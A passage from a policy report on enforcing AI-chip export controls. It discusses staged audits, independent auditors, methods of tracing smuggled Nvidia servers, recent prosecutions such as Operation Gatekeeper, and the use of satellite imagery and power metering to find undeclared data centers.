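The prosecutors say that the Nvidia manager and one of the Super Micro employees staged the audit by taking unsuspecting colleagues to a data center and hiding that the supposed user, Flying Tiger, had never leased enough space for the servers. According to the prosecutors, the Nvidia manager then reported the inspection as complete, Super Micro approved the sale of 130 servers, and smugglers took 74 of them to China. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" and want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

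The sampling rule would not have helped in Taiwan, because the audit took place before the sale, when there were no servers to count. Sending more people from the same companies would not necessarily have helped either, since honest colleagues were allegedly there and saw only what the organizers showed them. According to the Taipei Times (2026), prosecutors said the defendants were fully aware of both companies' strict control procedures. Insiders with that knowledge can prepare what inspectors will ask for.

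Smugglers can afford to reward such help. The Next Web reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips sell in China for about $1 million each, nearly double the American price. GZERO Media values the 74 servers at roughly $40 million, but at the Chinese price they would have sold for about $74 million.

Both the US and the Taiwanese charges involve colluding inspectors, but two cases can't show how common collusion is. Prosecutors learn of it only when a scheme is exposed, and honest inspectors who stop sales rarely make the news. Inspectors can also miss evasion without colluding. In 2024, a member of Super Micro's board led a review of 11 export transactions and found no sign of evasion. Gerut points out that Liaw's alleged scheme was under way at the time, according to the dates in the court records.

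### Accredited auditors

Avellar suggests using accredited private auditors who are independent of both BIS and the seller. Exporters could hire them voluntarily or because BIS made an audit a condition of the export. This would let BIS check many more sites without hiring many more people. BIS would first have to set up an accreditation system, which Aarne and Grunewald have proposed in detail. The January 2026 rule for H200 sales to China already relies on independent laboratories to test chips before shipment, though testing chips is much easier than inspecting a warehouse abroad.

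The three kinds of inspector have different strengths:

| Inspector | Access | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS officer | Needs the cooperation of the host country and the holder, but BIS can refuse future licenses | Trained in export controls, less often in server hardware | Gains nothing from the sale |
| Employee of Nvidia or a server maker | Has a right to visit under the sales contract | Knows the hardware and has the sales records | Works for a company that profits from the sale, and may earn a commission |
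| Accredited auditor | Depends on the contract or an export condition | Can specialize in testing servers | Gains nothing from the sale, but may want to keep the client |

The seller's technicians are probably the best at recognizing a dummy, but they have the least reason to look for one. An outside auditor could do nearly as well if the seller provided the serial numbers and testing tools. Access would be the easiest part to arrange, because a seller can refuse to ship until the buyer agrees in writing to outside inspections.

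The auditor's incentive is harder to get right. If the exporter chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Super Micro's financial audits, which did not concern exports, show that an outside auditor can quit more freely than an employee, but also that the company can then replace it. The accounting firm EY abruptly resigned as Super Micro's auditor in October 2024, and the company then hired BDO, which nobody has accused of wrongdoing. An export auditor's resignation would be more useful if the auditor had to report it to BIS and shipments stopped until a replacement had visited the site.

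BIS could also assign auditors itself and charge exporters a standard fee, so that auditors would have no incentive to please a client. The Atlantic Council suggests a related arrangement in which an outside monitor works with both BIS and a chip company.

Whoever chooses the auditors, BIS would need to repeat some of their inspections. If an auditor approved 20 emptied sites in a year and BIS reinspected 5 percent of all audited sites at random, BIS would have about a 64 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 20. At 10 percent, the chance would be about 88 percent. An auditor that could lose its accreditation over one false report would have a strong reason to open the boxes, as long as BIS officers also opened them during reinspections.

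## Searching for diverted chips

An inspector with a list can tell that a server is missing, but the list doesn't show where it went. To find it, or chips that were never listed, investigators look for traces of the sale or shipment.

| Source | What raises suspicion | What would confirm diversion | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Chips reach a transit country and soon leave for Hong Kong | Delivery papers or serial numbers from the Chinese end | Chips declared as something else |
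| Company ownership | A new firm with hidden owners places huge orders | Documents that show who gives the orders | Private agreements to hold shares for someone else |
| Chinese procurement notices | A university asks for a banned chip | A signed contract and proof of a recent import | Purchases by private companies |
| Online resale listings | A dealer in China offers banned chips | A test purchase, or a serial number that leads back to the exporter | Sales between people who know each other |
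| Bank reports | A dormant firm receives millions and passes them on | Payments that match a particular shipment | Accounts in countries that don't share information |
| Informants | A worker or rival reports a scheme | Whatever officers then find themselves | Schemes in which nobody talks |
| Trackers | A shipment leaves its declared route | A signal from China | Shipments that nobody suspected |

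### Customs records

Researchers can buy customs declarations from some countries, which list what was shipped, to whom and at what value. Researchers search these records for names such as "H100" and look for goods that pass through Southeast Asia on their way to China. AEOW/INPACT (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found six such shipments of A100s and H100s, together worth $642,060. One trail led through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. The shared name suggests a connection, but investigators would need company records to establish whether the two had the same owner.

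C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, published a larger study in September 2026 that combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and corporate data. In the trade data, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

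Two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One of them traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025. If all of that is part of the $13.4 million, that day accounts for about two-thirds of three years of shipments by value. Some valuable shipments had no figures for weight, insurance or freight, and their declared values were suspiciously round.

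Careless paperwork doesn't prove smuggling, and some shipments to Vietnam have an innocent explanation because the country has chip-testing facilities. But re-exporting a controlled chip from Vietnam to Hong Kong requires a US license, so Tom's Hardware is misleading when it calls the route technically legal. Outside researchers usually can't tell whether the exporter had a license. BIS can check its own files, so the same customs entry is more useful to the agency than to a nonprofit.

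### Chinese tenders and resale listings

Chinese universities and government bodies publish many of their tenders and contracts. For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS examined records from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026, and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 per chip. It also found that buyers often hid the chips inside large orders for many products, and that the sellers were often small regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products.

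Some records are stronger evidence than others. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University published a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded a contract, so the document shows only what the university wanted to buy. Even a signed contract doesn't show when a chip entered China. An A100 could have arrived legally before October 2022 and changed hands several times since.

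The same problem affects searches for military buyers. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analyzes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traces a network of 374 companies. Units and academies of the People's Liberation Army asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for A100s or A800s. But The Wire China notes that the records don't show whether controlled chips reached the military. Some of the requests may also predate the controls.

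Resale listings are more direct evidence that chips are in China. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a Financial Times investigation that found middlemen, data center operators and sellers of ready-built racks with Nvidia's B200. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of diversion. The number of listings is a poor estimate of the number of chips, because several dealers may offer the same rack and a swindler may offer one that doesn't exist. A test purchase would show whether the goods are real, and investigators could use a serial number to trace the first buyer.

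### Why the counts are lower limits

C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The procurement search covered about six months, and the totals include only chips that a document names. One contract for Peking University's health center lists "1 lot" of equipment without giving the number of AI chips, and another, for Minzu University of China, mentions only a "facial recognition server." A search for chip names would also miss anything a smuggler had declared as "adapters."

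The largest gap is probably private companies, which don't have to publish their purchases. This helps explain why 56 chips is such a tiny fraction of all smuggling through 2025, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (median).

A lower limit can still be too high if some entries are wrong, since a buyer may cancel a contract or an importer may describe an ordinary graphics card as an H100. Changes between studies are even harder to interpret. An earlier C4ADS investigation found $6.48 million worth of chips in several years of procurement records, but comparing this with the $1.7 million from six months wouldn't show whether smuggling had increased, because the researchers may have become better at searching and Chinese buyers who read about the studies may have stopped naming the chips.

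### Owners and payments

Company registers can show that a buyer with no obvious link to China has a parent company there. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, has been on a US blacklist since 2023, but its American affiliate Aivres has not. Asia Times reports that journalists traced Inspur's network using thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and visited sites in three regions. The article calls Aivres a subsidiary, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report that put Inspur's stake at 33 percent. A minority owner may or may not control a company, and investigators often need contracts or messages to find out.

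Payments can reveal who is behind an order even when the paperwork is false. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, and two of the smuggling cases involve payments that look odd in hindsight. Hao Global, a Texas company, was inactive for almost ten years before it began buying Nvidia chips in October 2024. In January 2025 a Hong Kong company wired it $1.5 million, and two days later Hao Global paid exactly that amount to the server maker Lenovo. In the other case, two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid a California computer dealer more than $176 million, although shipping companies normally receive money for carrying goods.

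Banks would raise many false alarms if they reported every such payment, because honest trading firms also pass money on quickly. Prosecutors cite the payments, but a bank report may not have started either case.

### Tips and rewards

An informant can point investigators to a single warehouse or order among thousands. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that in early 2024 BIS received an anonymous email that claimed a company was trying to send servers to China and included screenshots of the negotiations.

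The sellers had also become suspicious. According to the Department of Justice, the server maker found it "odd" that nobody from the supposed buyer in Thailand was included in the emails. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the buyer. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, about two years after the tip.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would let BIS pay whistleblowers out of the fines it collects. Grunewald, who supports such a program, told The Wire China that informants could receive a percentage of the penalty. The bill had not become law by early 2026.

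The reward for a tip would depend on who pays the fine. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping chip-making equipment to China (Fortune, 2026). A 10 percent reward would have been $25.2 million. A shell company with no money might pay nothing, so the program would work best against large manufacturers and distributors, whose employees also see the most orders. Rewards would also attract some false tips, and BIS would need staff to sort through them.

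### Trackers in shipments

Investigators who suspect a shipment can hide a tracker in it. A signal from Shenzhen would be much stronger evidence of diversion than a customs entry, and it could lead officers to a warehouse they didn't know about. Smugglers can defeat a tracker by searching the goods or repacking them. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly moved servers into unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind. A tracker inside a server is harder to find, but metal walls can block its signal.

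Officers tracking chips must also decide whether to stop a shipment at the airport or let it leave the country. They may never identify the buyer if they stop it, but letting it go in order to find the buyer risks losing the chips.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In Operation Gatekeeper, agents avoided that choice by secretly seizing the chips and waiting for the smugglers to come looking for them. The Department of Justice says the smugglers exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Covering Katy, a local Texas news site, reports that the ring's main buyer paid $53 million.

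That buyer was Alan Hao Hsu, who owned Hao Global. According to The Wire China, he first paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards, each with room for up to eight H100s, and claimed that the user was in the United States. In November 2024 a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and the court papers don't suggest that the company took part.

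BIS agents intercepted Hsu's next shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. The ring then allegedly switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN." Investigators found five shipments that went through these warehouses and say the smugglers exported the disguised chips to Canada.

In early May, someone told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent there two days later, and officers soon removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered the agent a $1 million ransom. On May 27, surveillance cameras recorded a team inspecting the relabeled chips. An associate then wired the ransom to a government-controlled account. The smugglers arrived with three trucks the next day, and BIS detained the goods.

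The operation recovered more than $50 million worth of chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Another vendor had also sent pallets to the warehouse, so the difference between this figure and Hsu's $53 million doesn't measure how many chips weren't recovered.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reported that sentencing was due on February 18, 2026, and that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who allegedly organized the relabeling, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly organized the inspection team. Both had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 and faced a jury trial in Houston. Their group chats are part of the evidence, and Hsu's guilty plea doesn't establish what Gong or Yuan knew.

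### The $300 million arrest

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money. Lui pleaded not guilty four days later, and the judge agreed to release him on bail of about $1.5 million, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*.

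Prosecutors say that Lui and others bought servers in 2023 and 2024, named buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, and sent the servers on to China. In January 2024 he allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that two months later, another member of the scheme emailed a Malaysian official to say that a Chinese buyer had received them. The email could be powerful evidence because it connects a specific order to China, but that order accounts for only about 2.5 percent of the alleged $300 million. For the rest, prosecutors may have to rely more on payments and shipping papers.

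Lui's lawyer told the court that Lui had known since 2025 that investigators were looking into a business partner in New York. If so, the investigation was under way well before the indictment of September 29, 2026.

### Taiwan's charges over 74 servers

The Taiwanese case suggests that smugglers can move large servers as well as loose chips. The alleged smugglers used forklifts and shipping containers, according to a New York Times report cited by GZERO Media. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted that such servers were too big to smuggle. Shipping a container creates booking and customs records that carrying a suitcase doesn't, but searching them won't help much if the declared contents are false.

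The prosecutors' case depends heavily on the claim that insiders staged an audit of the supposed user. If that is true, a genuine check of the user's leased space could have stopped the sale before anyone had to search for the machines. The charges against the nine defendants are still allegations.

### Megaspeed

Investigators have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since at least 2025, but no court has found that it diverted chips. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS, and was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS presents the figure as Megaspeed's total imports, but Tom's Hardware treats all of it as hardware that went to China.

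Megaspeed's ownership was one reason for suspicion. A Chinese gaming company owned it until 2023, when another Singapore firm, Swiftdata, bought it. It remains unclear who owns Swiftdata. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg also found gaps between Megaspeed's imports and its declared data center capacity. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites press reports of near-empty offices and of a Malaysian data center where US officials found chips still in boxes. Those chips had not reached China, but they were not being used for the cloud business either.

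US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises together in 2025 and questioned one of its executives. Singapore didn't find enough evidence to charge her, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Singapore is still investigating alleged false declarations and whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another country. The US Justice and Commerce Departments are conducting a criminal investigation. Jensen Huang has said he didn't believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, although Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

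By late November 2026, BIS had put seven companies on its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts their access to American technology. In *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan (2026) identifies them as Megaspeed; four companies in Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia that carry its name or belong to it; and two others in Singapore, including Swiftdata. BIS can blacklist a company without the proof required for a criminal conviction. Malaysia responded to the listings by advising its data centers not to host the companies or lease space to them.

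One of the listed companies, Speedmatrix, reportedly operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. That would be remote rental, which was often legal before November 2026. Investigators therefore have to distinguish chips shipped to China from chips that served Chinese customers from other countries. Customs records can help only with the first group.

### How long the cases took

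| Case | When chips moved | Charges or blacklisting | Where the chips went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Shipment in November 2024 | Charges public in December 2025 | Over $50 million worth seized; first shipment went to Hong Kong |
| Lui | 27 servers allegedly in China by March 2024 | Indictment in September 2026 | Allegedly China |
| Taiwan | Shipments after March 2025 at the earliest | Indictment in August 2026 | Allegedly China |
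| Megaspeed | Imports from 2022 | Blacklisting by November 2026 | Disputed; officials found some in Malaysia |

The Taiwanese date is an inference. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* describes what appears to be the same case and says it involved B300 chips. Nvidia announced those chips in March 2025, so the charges came at most about 17 months after the servers left.

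Public dates make the delay look longer than it was in some cases, because investigators often work in secret. In Operation Gatekeeper, investigators intercepted a shipment three months after the first one left and seized the New Jersey chips three months later, but didn't announce the case until December. In Lui's case, about 30 months passed between the alleged email to the Malaysian official and the indictment.

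Even a successful prosecution may come too late to stop the chips from being used. If Lui's 27 servers held eight H100s each and ran for those 30 months at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could have done about two-thirds of the computation in a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run. BIS recovered the New Jersey chips because they were still in the United States. Once a server is in China, US officials have no practical way to seize it, though they can punish the people who sent it if they can reach them.

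## Searching for undeclared clusters

To run smuggled servers, the buyer needs a building with plenty of electricity and cooling. Investigators who have lost track of the chips can look for such buildings instead, and the same search may turn up clusters that nobody declared.

| Trace | Where to look | What may hide or explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and construction | Free satellite images with 10-meter pixels | The owner may use an existing building |
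| Substation | Images with 50-centimeter pixels, or the utility's files | It may be indoors or serve a neighbor |
| Chillers and cooling towers | Images with pixels of 30 to 50 centimeters | The equipment may be indoors |
| Backup generators | The same images, or air quality permits | Factories and hospitals have them too |
| Heat | Thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels | Clouds, or another hot industrial process |
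| Electricity use | The utility's meters | Other machines in the same building |
| Orders for transformers and chillers | Records of suppliers and builders | The owner may order through a front company |
| Number and model of the chips | Inside the building | Dummy servers |

Identifying a data center requires more than one trace. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization finds and measures AI data centers, relies on a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. In China, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

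An owner who generates electricity on site can avoid some of the utility's records but leaves other traces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines.

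### From chips to megawatts

The more power a cluster uses, the harder it is to hide. Nvidia rates its own server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then another 20 percent for cooling and power losses at very large operators such as Google, or 40 percent elsewhere:

1.275 × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 kilowatts per H100,

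1.275 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.0 kilowatts per H100.

These figures are maximums, and the servers in a cluster seldom all reach them at once. Colossus had 200,000 chips, not all of them H100s, and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. That makes 1.5 kilowatts per chip a reasonable estimate for a working H100 cluster, though a cautious engineer would plan for up to 2.

At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the 758 H100s that exceed the 12-million-TPP rental threshold need about 1.1 to 1.5 megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 150 to 200 megawatts.

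Newer chips use more power but do much more computation per watt. Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server at up to 14.3 kilowatts, 40 percent more than the H100 server, so a B200 in a working cluster needs about 2.1 kilowatts. Its TPP is 2.3 times the H100's, so 334 B200s are enough to exceed the rental threshold, and together they need only about 0.7 megawatts.

As computing power per watt rises, a given amount of computing power will become easier to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google's data center in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, not counting cooling. Epoch AI expects it to reach the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 4.5 times the computing power for 1.7 times the electricity.

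### Which clusters stand out

| H100s | Power | How easy the cluster is to see from orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 MW | Invisible in an office building |
| 758 | 1.1 MW | Invisible in a factory or an existing data center |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Possibly visible on its own site, but easy to hide in a larger one |
| 33,000 to 67,000 | 50 to 100 MW | Usually visible, at least if the site is new |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Hard to miss, though it may look like an ordinary data center |

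A cluster of 758 H100s would take up less than a quarter of one of the 5-megawatt data halls that the Emirati company Khazna planned for Ajman. An operator could put the chips in a half-empty hall without changing anything outside the building. Many factories also use more than a megawatt, so the electricity bill wouldn't look unusual either.

The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings with no distinctive features. Smaller clusters still matter, because several can train a model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 5,000 chips per site. If those chips were H100s, each site would need only about 7.5 megawatts.

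Splitting up the chips also helps smugglers hide them. A single site with 100,000 H100s, about as many chips as smugglers may have moved into China in 2024, would need as much power as a large new substation can supply. Spread across 132 sites, the same chips would need little more than a megawatt per site.

Large clusters are harder to conceal because of their heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that their massive chillers make them identifiable. But Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

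### Finding data centers from orbit

Most published searches start with a tip. Epoch AI learns about data centers from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its researchers then searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

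A close search of a small area can reveal unlisted data centers that researchers weren't looking for. While searching a business park in New Albany for part of a Meta data center, Epoch AI came across new sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Searching a whole country is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. None of these publications gives a detection probability or a false alarm rate for a search that starts without a tip.

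Cost is another obstacle. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering Malaysia's 330,000 square kilometers once would cost at least $5 million. Analysts could save most of that by looking for cleared land in the free images, then buying detailed images of only the suspicious sites. They would miss any cluster in an older building, and in a rainy country they might have to wait for a clear day.

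Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The chance of finding a smuggler's cluster is probably lower, because many companies in the database announced their data centers themselves. But some of the missing 54 percent is not hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

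### Measuring a site

After finding a data center, analysts can estimate its size from its cooling equipment. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI calculated from this that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This is a weak test, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of computing equipment's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the estimate corresponds to 100,000 H100s,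 the real number would usually be between about 71,000 and 140,000, even if the analysts are right about the chip model.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. It had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Comparing several independent sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

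Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is in use. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters apart. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images often reveal the start of operations days or weeks before a public announcement. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu takes images by day and night, and that the company says a future group of satellites could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day.

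SatVu sells these thermal images but gives no error rates for them. Its claim that the monitoring works in any weather is doubtful, since thick clouds block the infrared light that thermal cameras record. A warm roof also looks much the same whether the machines underneath train AI models or mine cryptocurrency.

### The data centers in western China

According to Engadget, Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centers with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's sources say US officials now believe that smugglers have brought at least that many chips into China. That estimate doesn't show that the chips went to those data centers.

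If all 115,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 170 megawatts, which would be easy to see at one site. If they were divided equally among 36 data centers, each would have about 3,200 chips and need less than 5 megawatts. New buildings in an empty area might still stand out, particularly if investigators already knew their locations from planning documents.

Satellite images can reveal a data center's construction and signs that it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to follow a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, where builders started clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI inferred that the first building was running by June 2025 from colored smears around the cooling fans, which appear when the fans move while the satellite takes the picture. Later images showed water vapor above some of the towers.

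Images like these could confirm that operators in western China had built the data centers and turned them on, but not which chips were inside. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's computing equipment uses 170 megawatts and that its Huawei chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The same 170 megawatts could run about 117,000 H100s, slightly more than the total reported for western China.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data center uses, it infers them from estimates of what the owner has bought. That is sensible for Google or Huawei, but it would give wrong results for a company that hides its purchases. To prove that the western data centers contain smuggled chips, investigators would need delivery papers, serial numbers or a witness who has been inside.

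### Does the buyer have enough power?

A seller can use the same arithmetic before shipping. Running 10,000 H100s takes about 15 megawatts. If a buyer ordering that many can show a lease for only 5 megawatts, the seller should ask where the other two-thirds of the chips will go.

US officials say Nvidia should have asked whether OBON, the Bangkok company that Bloomberg identified as the buyer in the Super Micro case, had enough data center space for the servers it bought. According to Engadget, they say OBON didn't have the 100 megawatts it would have needed. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation, so a new one of that size should have been big news.

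The 100-megawatt figure is plausible. At roughly $280,000 for a server with eight H100s, OBON's purchases of about $2.5 billion would have paid for about 71,000 chips, which need 107 megawatts.

A calculation based on newer servers gives almost the same result. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* describes a Japanese company's plan to install 587 servers near Bangkok. Zawya's *Thailand Approves $1.99 Billion in New Investment* reports that the country's Board of Investment approved a $235.2 million server project by the same company's Thai subsidiary. If these are the same project, each server costs about $400,000. At that price, OBON's $2.5 billion would have bought about 50,000 B200s, which need 105 megawatts.

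The Japanese project also shows what a seller could expect to find. It needs only about 10 megawatts, yet the company announced the number of chips, the server maker and the approximate location. Thailand now screens data center proposals for their use of resources before investors can apply for tax incentives, so a seller could ask to see the result. If a project ten times as large had no comparable records, the seller would have reason to inquire further.

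Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "not a 'red flag' to be feared," and that owning servers helps startups raise money and secure data center space. This is a fair answer if a buyer is a few megawatts short or a few months behind schedule, but much less convincing if a company keeps receiving servers for two years with nowhere to put most of them.

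A seller could allow for growth by asking when the space will be ready and shipping the servers in stages. Documents from the buyer are not enough, since the alleged scheme in the Super Micro case included false leases. The seller could also call the landlord and the utility, or check overhead images of the site. For example, Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. Satellite images taken earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the structures may still have been incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but a seller with those images would have known to delay delivery.

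Passing the test is weak evidence that a company will keep the chips it orders. A company with 100 megawatts of ordinary web servers could show genuine leases and electricity bills, order 10,000 H100s and send them to China. It could also show several sellers the same 15 megawatts of spare capacity, unless the sellers shared information with each other.

### Why electricity can't count chips

After delivery, a utility's meters could show whether a data center is using as much power as its declared chips need. Malaysia plans to collect both figures, but power use at its data centers so far shows that a simple comparison can mislead. They were using 603 megawatts in June 2025, or 47 percent of the 1,276 megawatts they had declared as their maximum demand, according to *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025).

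The missing 673 megawatts would be enough for almost 450,000 H100s, but the gap does not show that so many chips have disappeared. The Energy Commission suspects that some companies requested more power than they had customers for, and new data centers usually take time to fill up. Many also run few AI chips or none.

Comparing power use with the number of chips installed would be better, but the result would still be rough. Chips use much less electricity when idle, and cooling needs change with the weather. The chip model also matters, because 10 megawatts can run about 6,700 H100s with a combined 106 million TPP, or 4,800 B200s with 171 million.

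Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects to the plan because power draw varies and there are no physical audits. It calls working out the number of chips from power use alone "virtually impossible", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

The meters can still reveal large discrepancies. Suppose that a site has declared 10,000 H100s, which should use about 15 megawatts when busy:

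| What happened | Power use | What officials can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips are there and busy | 15 MW | Nothing looks wrong |
| Smugglers took 500 | 14.25 MW | Nothing, because a slow week could look the same |
| Smugglers took 9,500 | 0.75 MW | Most of the chips are missing, idle or still in boxes |
| The owner added 10,000 undeclared chips | 30 MW | The site contains much more equipment than declared |

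A dishonest owner could hide the loss of 9,500 chips by running old servers or electric heaters. These would draw about 14 megawatts around the clock, but the electricity might be worth paying for over a few weeks if the owner expected an inspection.

Malaysia also wants to charge data centers for capacity they reserve but don't use. The Vanguard USA quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as saying a data center that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 will have to pay for the other 50. This should discourage inflated requests and make unexplained gaps easier to notice.

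### Inspecting a suspect site

Eventually, inspectors have to enter a suspect site. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with physical access to data centers could start counting chips and installing cameras with existing technology. A suspect site would have no registry entry to check, but inspectors could read the chips' serial numbers and ask Nvidia who bought them.

Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly. An owner with trucks and forklifts could remove a few hundred servers in a couple of days. Removing the chillers and the substation would take much longer, so inspectors who found 15 megawatts of working cooling equipment and rows of empty racks would have good reason to search nearby warehouses.

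US officials can't enter a building in another country on their own authority. At a declared site, the sales contract or an export license may give someone the right to visit. The owner of an undeclared cluster may never have signed anything, so inspectors need the owner's permission or the help of local authorities with the legal power to search. Singapore's participation made it possible for American and Singaporean officials to visit Megaspeed together in 2025.

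Searches for undeclared clusters abroad depend heavily on the host government. US officials couldn't have forced Malaysia to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, over claims that it may have channeled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Johari said on November 12, 2026, that Malaysia had no plans to investigate the company. Later that month he said that government agencies were checking it, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

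Johari also said that if US authorities need confirmation, "they can always check with the government." This would let Malaysia protect its sovereignty and its companies' secrets, but the US would have to trust an answer it couldn't check. A joint visit would be more convincing, because an American expert could test a random sample of servers while Malaysian officials controlled who entered and what the visitors saw.

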